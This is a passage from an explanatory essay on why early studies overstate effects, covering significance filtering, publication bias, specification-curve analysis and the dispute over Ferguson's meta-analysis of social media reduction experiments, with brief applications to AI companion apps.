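Applying the three-hour threshold from social media to chatbots could make them look too safe. OpenAI's report that fewer than 2 percent of teenagers use ChatGPT for over three hours without a break is reassuring only if danger begins at about three hours, but a chatbot can give dangerous advice in five minutes. A company could also cite the finding that 51 percent of lonely girls felt Instagram helped as a reason to expect the same of AI companions, but that inference would be as weak as the critics'.

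Haidt and Rausch also make an argument for caution that depends much less on the exact numbers. They argue that wrongly judging social media safe would do far more harm than wrongly judging it unsafe, because the second mistake would mainly make children wait until about 16 for an account, and they could keep in touch in other ways. Applied to AI companions, this argument assumes that children would lose little by waiting, which depends partly on whether companions help lonely people.

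## Why do early studies report effects that are too large?

The earliest published estimates of an effect tend to be too large, so even an accurate quotation from a study can overstate it. The first trials of a new product usually involve few people, and journals and companies pick out the striking results. The error is usually in the direction the researchers were looking for, so early studies can exaggerate how much chatbots relieve loneliness as easily as how much they cause it.

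### How a significance test picks out lucky results

Suppose that a companion app really does lower loneliness by 0.2 standard deviations. Many teams test it, each with n people who get the app and n who don't. Chance pushes each team's estimate of d above or below 0.2. The typical size of that error, the standard error, is about

SE = √(2/n).

With 25 people per group, the standard error is 0.28, which is larger than the true effect of 0.2. By convention, a result is statistically significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, here 1.96 × 0.28 = 0.55. A team that measured the effect exactly right would have to report no significant difference. A team could report a significant benefit only if its sample made the app look at least 2.7 times as effective as it is. About one team in nine would get a significant result.

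| People per group | Standard error | Smallest significant d | Share of studies that reach significance | Average size of d in those studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 11% | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 29% | 0.37 |
| 400 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 81% | 0.22 |

If only the significant results reach readers, the small studies report more than three times the true effect, and the large ones are nearly right. Statisticians call the share in the fourth column the study's power. In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) define the exaggeration ratio as the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. The ratio is 1.12 at 80 percent power, and they find that exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below about 50 percent. Small studies can also get the direction of the effect wrong. With 25 people per group, about one in 28 significant results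 would show the app making people lonelier.

A study with thousands of participants can still be too small if the true effect is tiny. Gelman and Carlin re-examine a survey of 2,972 Americans in which 56 percent of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, against 48 percent for other parents. Earlier research on births suggests that any true difference is well under one percentage point. The survey's standard error was 3.3 points, so only a gap above 6.5 points could be statistically significant. Even if the true difference were a full point, significant results would be eight times too large on average, and about one in five would have the wrong sign.

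An inflated estimate also leads later researchers to recruit too few people. A trial needs about 2 × (2.8/d)² people per group for 80 percent power, where d is the standardized effect size. Researchers who believe a published d of 0.69 will recruit 33 people per group. If the true d is 0.2, they need 392 per group, and their trial with 33 has a 13 percent chance of reaching significance.

The exaggeration ratio depends on a guess about the true effect, which is what the study was meant to find out. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, recommends such calculations to others but says he wouldn't typically use them himself, because he dislikes summarising results by significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, was surprised by this, since Gelman's 2014 paper with Carlin recommends them rather forcefully. The calculation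 is still useful for showing how little a small study can reveal. With 25 people per group, significant estimates average 0.67 if the true d is 0.1 and 0.71 if it is 0.3, so a reader who sees "d = 0.7" can hardly tell which true effect is behind it.

### Other ways to overstate an effect

People also filter results when they decide what to publish, which is called publication bias. Editors prefer clear findings, researchers don't write up dull ones, and a company can run five trials of its app and advertise one. This pushes published estimates away from zero, towards whichever of harm or benefit looks more newsworthy or more useful to the publisher.

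Flexible analysis pushes results towards the researchers' hypothesis. Researchers must decide which questionnaire to treat as the main measure, whom to exclude and what to adjust for, and they can make those decisions after seeing how they change the result. Suppose a team with 25 people per group measures five unrelated outcomes, each with a true effect of 0.2, and reports the largest estimate. That estimate will be 0.53 on average. The inflation is usually smaller in practice because real outcomes are often related. It can happen even when the researchers are honest.

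Reporting only the subgroup in which a treatment "worked" also inflates the effect. If a trial with 100 people per group splits them by sex and age into four equal subgroups, the largest of the four measured effects will average 0.49 even if the true effect is 0.2 in every subgroup. Reviewers can make the same mistake with whole studies. Jané (2024), in *A Statistical Interrogation of "The Case for Causality, Part 1"*, objects that Rausch and Haidt sorted social media experiments into groups after the results were known, so readers don't know what other groupings they tried.

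Inactive control groups usually make a product look more helpful than it is. If half the participants get a new app and the rest go on a waiting list, the app group also gets novelty, attention and hope. An app might beat a waiting list by 0.5 standard deviations but a paper diary by only 0.1.

Participants who guess the hypothesis tend to shift their answers towards it. Someone asked to give up Instagram for a week can easily guess what the researchers expect, and she will always know whether she is using it. Researchers can ask at the end what people thought the study was about, or mix the important questions with irrelevant ones, but many don't.

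Before-and-after studies without a control group count changes that would have happened anyway as effects of the product. People tend to look for help when they feel worst. Suppose loneliness scores a month apart correlate at 0.7, and people sign up when they are one standard deviation lonelier than average. A month later they will be only 0.7 standard deviations above average, even if the app does nothing, and the study will report an improvement of 0.3 standard deviations. If the researchers had recruited unusually contented people, the same design would make a harmless app look harmful.

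Researchers who measure outcomes minutes after a conversation are measuring a passing mood. Most pleasant experiences would improve the results of such a test, and seeing a classmate's holiday photos might worsen them. Either result probably overstates the lasting effect, and a product that comforts people at first could even leave them lonelier a year later.

### What makes effects look too small

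Short treatments can miss harm or benefit that builds up slowly, and they can also measure withdrawal. Haidt reports in *Social Media is a Major Cause of the Mental Illness Epidemic* (After Babel, 2023) that among studies tracking the same people over time, only one of seven that measured them a week or less apart found an effect of social media, while 24 of 33 with gaps of a month or more did. He suggests that people who stop suddenly feel worse for a few weeks. That is plausible, but Rausch also created these groups after the results were known, and longer gaps leave more time for other influences.

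People who don't comply dilute the measured effect. If only half of those told to quit an app do so, an effect of 0.2 on quitters will appear as 0.1 for the whole group.

Random errors in self-reports weaken correlations. A measure's reliability is the share of its variation that isn't random error. As long as the errors are random, the observed correlation equals the true one times the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If teenagers' estimates of their screen time have a reliability of 0.5 and the mood questionnaire 0.8, a true correlation of 0.20 appears as 0.13.

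An average across different kinds of people can hide a large effect on a few of them, or opposite effects that cancel out. But looking for those few gives researchers more subgroups to choose from. Johannes, Masur and colleagues argue in *How should we investigate variation in the relation between social media and well-being?* that the field has learned less than it could from studies of individual differences.

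None of this predictably cancels the inflation. Poor compliance can dilute the effect in a study, and the study can still be published only because its estimate came out too high.

### Screens, potatoes and heroin

The best-known dispute over flexible analysis began in January 2019, when Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski of the University of Oxford published a study of technology and adolescent wellbeing. Earlier researchers had drawn conflicting conclusions from large public surveys, partly because they combined different questions. *Improving Transparency*, a chapter of Orben's thesis based on the study, explains how specification-curve analysis deals with this. A specification is one complete set of choices about which answers measure wellbeing, which measure technology use, and whether to adjust for things such as family background. The researcher runs every defensible specification, or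 a sample of them, and plots the results in order of size.

Orben and Przybylski used three surveys covering 355,358 young people. The British survey alone could be analyzed in 603,979,752 ways, of which they ran 20,004. The table shows some of the median results. Each is the difference in wellbeing, in standard deviations, associated with one standard deviation more technology use.

| Survey | Specifications included | Median association |
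|---|---|---|
| Youth Risk Behavior Survey (US) | All | −0.035 |
| | Electronic devices only | −0.071 |
| | Television only | −0.012 |
| Monitoring the Future (US) | All | −0.005 |
| | Social media only | −0.031 |
| Millennium Cohort Study (UK) | All | −0.032 |
| | Social media only | −0.056 |
| | Wellbeing reported by adolescents | −0.046 |
| | Wellbeing reported by caregivers | about 0 |
| | Without control variables | −0.068 |
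| | With control variables | −0.005 |

Technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in wellbeing, which Orben judged probably too small to justify a change in policy. The two researchers ran the same analysis on other factors for comparison. In the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, the negative association with wellbeing was 0.9 times as large for eating potatoes as for technology use, and 4.3 times as large for being bullied. In the British data, it was 1.5 times as large for wearing glasses as for technology use.

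The potato comparison is weaker than it sounds. Its technology measure averaged television and electronic devices, and the association for devices alone was about 1.7 times that for potatoes. Ratios like these also become meaningless when the denominator is close to zero. In Monitoring the Future, listening to music had 33 times the negative association of technology use, mainly because the figure for technology was so small.

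Some people who repeated the finding changed its meaning. Digital Wellbeing's *Are we underestimating digital media harm?* said the study had found social media no more linked to wellbeing than potatoes, but the potato comparison covered television and devices of all kinds. A statement from the Oxford Internet Institute referred to "the 0.4% contribution of screen use" to young people's mental health. The 0.4% was an upper limit on a correlation, but "contribution" implies that screens had a causal effect of that size.

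Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues replied to the Oxford study in the same journal in 2020. According to the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Teens and Tech*, Haidt and Twenge had called the study "impressive and important". They argued that six of its choices, each defensible, together shrank the association. In particular, it combined social media with television and girls with boys. When Twenge, Haidt and other colleagues later reran the analysis with the Oxford assumptions, they got the same result, equivalent to a correlation below 0.05. For girls and social media alone, they got about 0.20. In a Gulf News opinion piece, *Why social media is riskier for kids than screen time*, the critics described the link for girls as ten times as large as the Oxford figure. This ratio, too, has a denominator near zero, and a correlation of 0.20 still leaves 96 percent of the variation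 unexplained.

The choice of control variables may matter more than any other choice in the analysis. In the British data, adjusting for them cut the median association from −0.068 to −0.005. But if heavy phone use causes trouble at home, adjusting for that trouble removes part of the real effect. In *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being* (2020), Twenge, Blake and colleagues make this objection to a companion study by Orben and Przybylski, which controlled for closeness to parents and parents' distress. The potato study had similar controls. A survey taken at one moment can't show whether the phone use or the trouble at home came first, so the data can't settle this.

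The critics then made a comparison as misleading as the one with potatoes. Digital Wellbeing quotes their 2020 reply as claiming that social media use is "far more important" for girls' wellbeing than exercise, "or even than heroin use". A correlation depends on both how common a behaviour is and how much harm it does. If 1 percent of girls used heroin and their wellbeing was one standard deviation lower, the correlation would be about 0.10. If 30 percent were heavy social media users and their wellbeing was 0.2 standard deviations lower, the correlation would be about 0.09. The two would look about equally "important", even though heroin would be five times as bad for the girls who used it.

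In their reply, Orben and Przybylski changed some of the disputed choices and still found an association of only about −0.05 for screen time. Orben's 2020 review of earlier research on social media put the correlation between −0.10 and −0.15, according to After Babel. The two sides are therefore much closer on social media than the comparisons to "potatoes" and "heroin" suggest. Chance doesn't explain the larger figure for girls, since the samples are huge and other researchers have found the same pattern, but that doesn't settle whether social media causes it.

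Semken and Rossell (2022), in *Specification Analysis for Technology Use and Teenager Well-Being*, object to using the median because it gives an analysis that omits an important control as much weight as one that includes it. When they simulated a treatment with no effect, a test on the median found an effect every time. The median can also hide results that point in opposite directions. They reanalysed the British data, giving more weight to the models that fit it better. Adolescents who used social media for seven hours or more a day had 2.72 times the odds of depressive symptoms of those who used none (confidence interval 1.92 to 3.85). When parents judged their children's difficulties, heavy users had about half the odds of difficulties that non-users had. Orben takes the gap between parents' and children's answers as a hint that the link may partly reflect one person filling in both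 questionnaires. Semken and Rossell think that two real and opposite associations may have cancelled out. The 2.72 compares the heaviest users with non-users, so it doesn't describe typical teenagers. Semken and Rossell also stress that none of their results shows cause.

*Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies* (2025) applies a third method to the 2019 specifications and estimates an effect of −0.01, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.01. This doesn't answer the critics, because the estimate averages over the choices they dispute. Adding more specifications doesn't help if some are bad. *IPMAN* (2026) mentions a critic's objection that a study with 3.6 billion specifications overstated uncertainty because many of them were poorly justified. The dispute has moved to newer data, where Przybylski and Vuorre (2025) reject the charge of "blending" different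 years.

Specification curves are still a good defence against a researcher who shows only the most flattering result. Orben used one to check an earlier analysis of social media by Twenge and colleagues. Their specifications fell at the 12th percentile, so most of the alternatives gave a less negative result. Running thousands of alternative analyses is also getting easier. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) uses AI agents to reanalyse published papers and plots each new estimate as a multiple of the published one, so a reader can see whether the published estimate is at the edge of the range.

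### How to check for inflation

The quickest check is to compare the reported effect with 1.96 × √(2/n), the smallest effect that could have been statistically significant with n people per group. With 20 people per group, that minimum is 0.62 standard deviations, so a reported effect of 0.65 may be mostly luck.

When there are several studies, a reader can use a funnel plot to check whether some results are missing. Each dot is a study, with its effect on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical, and the most precise studies at the top. Small studies scatter more widely, so without bias the dots form a symmetrical funnel. If small studies with disappointing results are missing, one bottom corner is empty. Egger's test measures this asymmetry by fitting a line that predicts each study's effect from its standard error. A slope clearly different from zero means the funnel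 is lopsided.

A lopsided funnel plot can have causes other than publication bias. Small trials may recruit lonelier people or supervise them better, and so have larger true effects. The formula for the standard error of d also includes d itself, which makes the plot slightly asymmetric. With fewer than about ten studies, Egger's test misses most bias, so a finding of "no evidence of publication bias" in a review of six trials does little to rule it out.

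Trim-and-fill is a method of correcting for a lopsided funnel plot. It removes the most extreme small studies from the crowded side, estimates the centre of the rest, then puts the removed studies back and adds a mirror image of each. The method assumes that the missing studies are the most extreme ones, whereas journals more often filter by significance, and it tends to correct too little. When effects vary a lot between studies, it may also add studies when none are missing.

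Regression-based corrections estimate the true effect by extending Egger's line to a standard error of zero, as if to an infinitely large study. In the companion-app example, the significant studies have an average effect of 0.69 when the standard error is 0.28 and 0.22 when it is 0.07. A straight line through these points gives an effect of about 0.07 at a standard error of zero, well below the true 0.2. Using the squared standard error instead gives about 0.19. The squared version is usually more accurate when a real effect exists and the straight line when it doesn't, so the analyst has to decide which is likely before choosing. If every trial is small, both methods extrapolate far beyond the data.

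Selection models estimate how likely studies with different results are to be published. Suppose 100 teams run the trial with 25 people per group, and journals print all 11 significant results but only nine of the other 89. Readers see 20 studies with an average d of about 0.42, and more than half are significant, which is far too many for trials that small. A selection model uses such an excess to estimate the likely true effect. It needs dozens of studies, including some that found nothing, and its estimate depends on the assumed publication rule.

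Preregistration addresses the problem earlier, by having researchers publish their hypothesis, main outcome and planned analysis before collecting data. Readers can then compare the plan with the paper. This limits flexible analysis only if the plan is specific and somebody checks it, and it doesn't force anyone to publish a null result. Some journals also accept studies based on their plans, before anyone knows the results. For a young field with five small trials, one large preregistered trial is more useful than any statistical correction. Preregistration works poorly for public survey data, though, because researchers can't prove that they hadn't already looked at the data, so Orben used specification curves instead.

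## Is the average effect of social media on mental health close to zero?

Researchers have run dozens of small trials of social media and a few large ones, and the best-known attempt to pool them led to a public dispute. In early 2024, Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, published a meta-analysis of 27 experiments. In 20 of them, participants reduced or stopped their social media use for between one day and ten weeks. In most of the others, participants used social media for 5 to 30 minutes in a laboratory. The average effect was d = 0.088 (confidence interval −0.018 to 0.197), where a positive number means that people felt better with less social media or worse with more.

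Because the interval included zero, Ferguson concluded that his result undermined the claim that cutting down would improve teenagers' mental health. He went further in a tweet he later deleted, writing that reducing social media time "has NO impact on mental health". His result didn't support the tweet, since the interval also included an average benefit of almost a fifth of a standard deviation.

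He had a better argument. He had decided in advance that an effect below d = 0.21 was too small to matter, and his whole interval lies below that. Jané, a graduate student who specialises in meta-analysis, saw no good justification for the threshold and pointed out that the interval describes only the average effect. When Jané reran the data, he got the same average with a slightly wider interval (−0.031 to 0.206), partly because he used a method meant for small sets of studies. His prediction interval, which estimates the range of true effects in experiments like these, ran from −0.41 to 0.59. If the true effects follow a bell curve, nearly a third of such experiments have a true effect above 0.2, and slightly more than a third have one below zero. The dispute is largely about why the effects differ so much.

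### Errors in the data

Zach Rausch, Jonathan Haidt and David Stein, an independent scholar, replied in three parts. *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments* (After Babel, 2024) sets out their case. Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation* blames social media for much of the rise in teenage mental illness.

They object most to how Ferguson treated an experiment by Lepp and Barkley. Forty people spent separate half-hours on a treadmill, doing schoolwork, using social media and sitting in a quiet room. Their mood fell while they used social media, but it fell further while they sat in the quiet room. Ferguson compared those two conditions and recorded −0.365, the strongest benefit of social media in his set. Lepp endorsed Stein's account of the study, but Ferguson told Lepp that he was comfortable with his own reading. Stein substituted +0.27, based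 on how mood changed during the social media session. Neither number is clearly right, because sitting in a quiet room is a poor stand-in for what people do when they put their phones away, and a before-and-after change doesn't compare social media with any other activity.

After Babel lists other problems. Ferguson gave a two-week experiment by Brailovskaia and colleagues an effect of exactly zero, although they had reported less depression and more life satisfaction among people who cut their use by 30 minutes a day. He explained that most differences between the groups weren't significant and that the averages were close together six months later. Yet he had calculated an effect of −0.298 for a dissertation with no significant results. He also counted too many people in three experiments. He used 600 for one that had usable data from 297, 82 for one whose relevant groups had 53, and 80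 for Lepp and Barkley's. All three had negative effects, so the inflated counts gave those effects too much weight. Ferguson accepted two of the critics' five corrections to sample sizes.

Two studies arguably didn't belong in the set. In one, which had no control group, pupils went without their phones for a school day. In the other, people posted more often on Facebook, but the study didn't measure how long they spent there.

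Changing only the number for Lepp and Barkley raises the average to 0.106 (0.002 to 0.210), according to After Babel. Correcting both disputed effects and the three sample sizes, and dropping those two studies, raises it to 0.146 (0.048 to 0.244). Stein argues that Ferguson's result was insignificant only because of Ferguson's errors. But if one debatable number out of 27 decides whether the result is significant, significance is a poor basis for either side's conclusion. The critics found that every major error had lowered the average. Ferguson's judgement calls may have tended to lower it, or the critics may have looked hardest at the results they disbelieved. Their major corrections do not change the largest positive effect in the set, d = 0.80 from a one-week trial.

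### Which outcomes, and how long a break

Ferguson gave each study a single score by averaging measures as different as depression, loneliness, self-esteem and passing mood, and he didn't publish which ones he used. Haidt's theory is mainly about depression and anxiety. When Stein kept only the 11 studies that measured either, the average effect was 0.26 (0.13 to 0.40). But the scores were still Ferguson's composites, which Stein considers very weak evidence. All 11 studies also tested breaks of a week or more, so either the outcomes measured or the length of the breaks could explain the higher average.

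Rausch and Haidt think length matters because heavy users may go through up to two weeks of withdrawal when they stop. The first version of their post gave simple averages of the effect sizes: 0.20 for ten experiments of two weeks or more, 0.09 for six one-week experiments and −0.17 for four shorter ones. Jané objected that a simple average counts a study of 88 people as much as one of 1,661, and that the post gave no intervals. With proper weights, he got 0.177 for the long experiments (−0.005 to 0.360), 0.154 for the one-week ones (−0.098 to 0.407) and −0.172 for the shortest (−0.443 to 0.099). The exposure experiments averaged 0.082 (−0.151 to 0.315).

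Rausch and Haidt then added weighted averages and intervals to their post. The new averages were 0.16 (0.06 to 0.26) for the long experiments, 0.08 (−0.21 to 0.37) for the one-week group, and −0.17 (−0.28 to −0.05) for the shortest experiments. They had also added the Facebook-posting study to the one-week group. They kept their conclusion and explained that they had left these statistics out on purpose because Ferguson's data couldn't support a valid pooled analysis. Jané asked why they had averaged the data at all if they believed that.

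The two sides' averages for the ten long experiments are almost identical, but only Jané's interval includes zero. His model assumes that true effects vary equally in every group, so the widely varying results of the short experiments widen the interval for the long ones. Rausch and Haidt seem to have analysed each group separately. Even using Jané's figures, the gap between the longest and shortest experiments is about 0.35, with an interval from roughly 0.02 to 0.68. This gives the withdrawal theory some support, but that support is weaker because Rausch and Haidt chose the groups after seeing the results.

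Jané also fitted a straight line relating effect to study length and found almost no slope, 0.001 per extra week (−0.068 to 0.071). Rausch and Haidt attributed this flat result to one ten-week study by Collis and Eggers, in which students limited Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat to ten minutes a day each. The students moved to messaging apps and ended up with more screen time than the control group, so Rausch and Haidt consider the experiment a failure. Jané replied that few people regard messaging as social media, and that a study shouldn't be excluded from a review because its researchers checked what participants did. A prediction of what a ban on a few apps would do needs to account for this kind of switching.

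In *A Response to Jonathan Haidt's Response* (2024), Jané fitted a curve instead, with and without that study. Benefits rose at first and then slowly fell, but the results were too uncertain for a firm conclusion. He also moved the cut-off, reasoning that if withdrawal can last two weeks, a cautious analyst would keep only experiments longer than that. The average effect in those experiments was 0.098 (−0.045 to 0.241).

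This calculation mistakenly leaves out two experiments by Hunt and colleagues. Jané's code lists them as lasting one week, but Stein gives their lengths as three and four weeks, and Jané himself had grouped them with the long experiments. They showed benefits of 0.23 and 0.37. Including them would raise his average to between about 0.12 and 0.14, and would probably tilt his flat line slightly upwards.

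In *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, Thrul, Devkota and colleagues (2025) dropped the seven exposure experiments and split the other 20 by length of break, with a cut-off at one week. Shorter breaks worsened mental health (−0.175) and longer ones improved it (0.156), perhaps most at around three weeks. In *Unjustifiable Methods and How I plan to fix this* (2024), Jané complained that Thrul and colleagues had used Ferguson's effect sizes without checking them and had picked yet another cut-off. The table gives the figures from Thrul and colleagues' preprint, which include standard errors.

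| Analysis | Experiments | Average d | Interval | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferguson | 27 | 0.088 | −0.018 to 0.197 | – |
| Jané | 27 | 0.088 | −0.031 to 0.206 | Stricter interval |
| After Babel | 27 | 0.106 | 0.002 to 0.210 | One effect replaced |
| After Babel | 25 | 0.146 | 0.048 to 0.244 | Seven corrections |
| After Babel | 11 | 0.26 | 0.13 to 0.40 | Only studies of depression or anxiety |
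| After Babel | 10 | 0.16 | 0.06 to 0.26 | Two weeks or longer |
| Jané | 10 | 0.177 | −0.005 to 0.360 | Two weeks or longer |
| Jané | 5 | 0.098 | −0.045 to 0.241 | Longer than two weeks |
| Thrul and colleagues | 16 | 0.169 | 0.04 to 0.30 | One week or longer |
| Thrul and colleagues | 4 | −0.168 | −0.28 to −0.05 | Under one week |

Males argues in *Researchers agree on a solid consensus in the great "meta-analysis" quarrel* that all this confirms social media has almost no effect. The table doesn't support that conclusion, because every estimate for the longer breaks is positive and most lie between 0.1 and 0.2. Jané, whom Males counts on his side, thinks that social media probably harms mental health on average, but that these trials aren't good evidence of it. Jané has since recalculated the effects on depression and anxiety from the original studies, and posts the results on a public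 page that he updates.

### Newer and larger trials

*The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) pooled 32 randomised trials with 5,544 participants. After removing problematic results, it found improvements of 0.19 in depression, 0.28 in anxiety and 0.22 in wellbeing, in units almost identical to Cohen's d. With every result included, the improvement was 0.17 for anxiety and 0.22 for depression. Haidt and Rausch describe these improvements as consistent, while Burnell and colleagues see "only weak support" for restricting social media. The two teams interpret the same numbers differently because they disagree about how large an effect must be to matter.

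A later review, *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* (2026), combines 35 experiments on 7,160 participants, most of college age. Depressive symptoms improved by 0.22 (0.12 to 0.32), anxiety by 0.19 (0.05 to 0.34) and wellbeing by 0.36 (0.10 to 0.63). Longer breaks had larger effects on depression, which supports Rausch and Haidt's view of break length better than anything in Ferguson's data.

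Most of these trials are small, however, and the participants know whether they have given up social media. The ten trials in *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (2025) had 1,491 participants in total, or about 75 per group. A trial of that size can reach significance only if its measured effect is above about 0.32 standard deviations, so selective publication of significant results could easily inflate the average.

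The largest experiments found smaller effects. By far the largest study Ferguson included was by the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues, who paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018. It had 1,661 participants and found an effect of 0.09, with an interval of about −0.01 to 0.19 by Jané's formula. Before the 2020 US election, Allcott and another team ran two experiments with a total of about 35,000 adults. Compared with controls who left for only the first week, people who deactivated Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.06 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, and people who deactivated Instagram improved by 0.04.

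These results are hard to reconcile with an average benefit of 0.2 from quitting one app, but they don't rule out a larger effect from quitting all social media, because people who left Facebook could still use TikTok or YouTube. The results also come from the weeks before an election, when Facebook may have been more upsetting than usual. The participants were adults, and teenagers may respond differently.

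In 2020, Meta also ran an experiment with the research company Nielsen in which randomly chosen users left Facebook for a week. According to Haidt and Rausch, who draw on documents from a lawsuit, Meta reported in its summary that these users had less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta called off further work and dismissed the result as tainted by the "existing media narrative". Participants' expectations may have affected the result, but that is also true of nearly every trial above. Meta withheld the result, which shows that publication bias can hide evidence of harm.

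### Studies of time spent

Far more researchers have compared teenagers who use social media a lot with those who use it little. Ferguson, Kaye and colleagues (2024), in *There is no evidence that social media use is correlated*, pooled 46 such studies and concluded that current research can't support claims that social media causes depression or anxiety in young people. The overall effect was negligible, with no clear difference between the sexes or between one-off and long-term studies, according to Simply Psychology's *Time Spent on Social Media & Adolescent Mental Health Problems*. The title goes further than the conclusion, because evidence can be weak without being absent. Ferguson lists both of his meta-analyses among his publications in *Declaration ISO NetChoice's Renewed Preliminary Injunction* (2024), which he wrote for a technology trade group challenging a California law on children's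 online safety.

In March 2026, JAMA published a news story, carried by Information for Practice, with the headline *Major meta-analysis links social media to worse youth mental health*. The meta-analysis, *Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development* (Teague, Somoray and colleagues, 2026), combined 153 studies that followed children over time, 69 of which covered social media. Social media use had a correlation of 0.09 with depression (0.06 to 0.12), 0.11 with self-injurious thoughts and behaviour (0.01 to 0.27) and −0.07 with academic achievement (−0.11 to −0.02).

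Ferguson told the Science Media Centre, in *expert reaction to systematic review and meta-analysis*, that screen time might predict "barely 1% or less" of mental health outcomes. This is correct for a correlation of 0.09, which explains 0.8 percent of the variation (0.09 squared). But a share of variation is hard to picture. If scores follow a bell curve and teenagers are split into heavier-using and lighter-using halves, about 53 percent of the heavier users would have above-average depressive symptoms, compared with 47 percent of the lighter users.

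It is harder to tell whether social media causes that difference, because only about a fifth of the effects that Teague and colleagues extracted took into account how children were doing at the start. Suppose that social media use and depression correlate at 0.12 when a study begins, and that depression scores at the start correlate at 0.6 with scores a year later. Even if social media had no further effect, use at the start would then correlate with later depression at 0.12 × 0.6 = 0.072, which is most of the 0.09. Adjusting for depression at the start would leave about 0.02. Orben, now at the University of Cambridge, told the Science Media Centre that children who are already struggling may spend more time on social media, but she also thought the review strengthened the case that there might be harm. The correlation was 0.12 when researchers followed up within a year but only 0.04 after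 one to three years, so any harm may fade.

James Cook University's press release, *Study links youth digital media use to later risks*, blurs the distinction between types of media by linking "higher levels of media use" to more depressive symptoms. Teague and colleagues found little connection between video games and depression or anxiety. They also found too few studies of chatbots to pool them across all outcomes.

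Combining different mental health outcomes can also hide a link. Haidt and Rausch cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Jeff Hancock and colleagues, covering 226 studies, which found that social media use had a correlation of 0.01 with overall wellbeing, but 0.13 with depression and 0.18 with anxiety. *Why Three Studies by Vuorre and Przybylski Should Not Be Used* applies the same objection to research that others often cite as reassuring. Separating the outcomes is reasonable because the harms under dispute are mainly depression and anxiety, but it doesn't show whether social media use leads to these problems or the reverse.

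There are so many reviews that anyone can find one to quote. When Mansfield and colleagues (2025) searched for recent reviews on young people, technology and mental health, they got 3,403 results. They ranked these by Altmetric score, which measures attention in, for example, news and social media, and worked down the list until they had 25. This is a sensible way to study which reviews influence public debate, but it would be risky to estimate social media's effect on mental health from them, since reviews with striking conclusions probably attract more attention.

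### Is it safe, and did it cause the rise?

Haidt and Rausch's chapter in the *World Happiness Report 2026* separates the question of whether social media is reasonably safe for the adolescents who use it today from the question of whether its spread in the early 2010s was a major cause of the later rise in depression, anxiety and self-harm in many Western countries. A product could injure many users without being the main cause of a national trend. Haidt and Rausch accuse Mark Zuckerberg of confusing the two questions when he cited a National Academies report to the US Senate. The report did not find that social media changes adolescents' mental health "at the population level", but it included a long chapter on harms to individuals.

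They ask readers to judge safety by the standard of a civil trial, in which the more probable side wins, and they describe their chapter as the case for the prosecution. They rely on surveys, parents and teachers, company documents, correlations, long-term studies, trials and natural experiments. Some of this evidence doesn't concern an average effect on mood. In an Instagram survey, 13 percent of users aged 13 to 15 reported receiving unwanted sexual advances on the platform in the previous week. If that is right, a trial that found an average effect of zero wouldn't show that Instagram is safe.

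Their extrapolation from this survey is careless, though. They apply the 13 percent to 39 million Americans aged 10 to 19 who use any platform and get 5.7 million victims a week, but 13 percent of 39 million is 5.1 million. The 13 percent also describes only Instagram users aged 13 to 15, not older teenagers, younger children or people who use only YouTube. The true number may still be in the millions, but that percentage isn't enough to establish it.

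Several sceptics reject the claim that social media causes mental health problems. The psychologist Candice Odgers argued in *Nature* that young people who already have mental health problems use social media more, or differently. Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies she cites don't show this: one didn't measure time on social media, one found no such effect, and one found effects in both directions for girls. In an endnote they mention a new long-term study that found no sign that social media use predicts later symptoms in boys or girls, and say they have asked for its data.

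They answer the historical question more cautiously, arguing that harm on the scale they describe makes it plausible that social media contributed substantially to the rise in depression. This step is weaker than the rest, because teenagers were also bullied and lost sleep before Instagram, and a count of harmed users today can't show how many would have had similar experiences in 2005. To explain the trend, researchers would need to know how much these harms increased and how much of the rise in depression that increase could account for.

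### Small averages and large populations

Haidt and Rausch use the trials to estimate how much depression a small average effect could cause. They take a wellbeing questionnaire with a mean of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, on which a score below 41 suggests clinical depression. If scores follow a bell curve, 7.7 percent of people score that low. If less social media raised everyone's score by 0.22 standard deviations, the share would fall to 5.0 percent. From this, they claim that two weeks of cutting down could reduce clinical depression by about a third.

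The calculation is correct, and it is a good answer to anyone who considers d = 0.2 trivial by definition. But the result depends heavily on the effect size used, as applying the same method to the smaller estimates shows.

| Average improvement | Share below the cut-off | Fewer per 100 people | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | – | – |
| 0.04 (Instagram experiment, 2020) | 7.1% | 0.6 | 7% |
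| 0.06 (Facebook experiment, 2020) | 6.8% | 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.09 (Ferguson) | 6.4% | 1.2 | 16% |
| 0.22 (Haidt and Rausch) | 5.0% | 2.7 | 35% |

Even an effect size of 0.06 would mean about 320,000 fewer people below the cut-off among 39 million adolescent users, if it applied to them. This would count as too small to matter under Ferguson's threshold of 0.21, but few health ministers would dismiss it if the benefit were real and cheap.

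The method also assumes that everyone's score rises equally, which can't be inferred from an average. A trial would have to report how many participants crossed the cut-off. Nobody knows whether the improvement would last beyond a few weeks.

The best objection to the argument is that multiplying an effect by a large population makes it more important but no more certain, and multiplies any bias in the estimate too. If participants' expectations alone raised scores by 0.1, the same calculation would produce about 520,000 cases of depression that social media hadn't caused. The gap between 0.05 in the largest experiments and 0.2 in the pooled small ones therefore matters a great deal.

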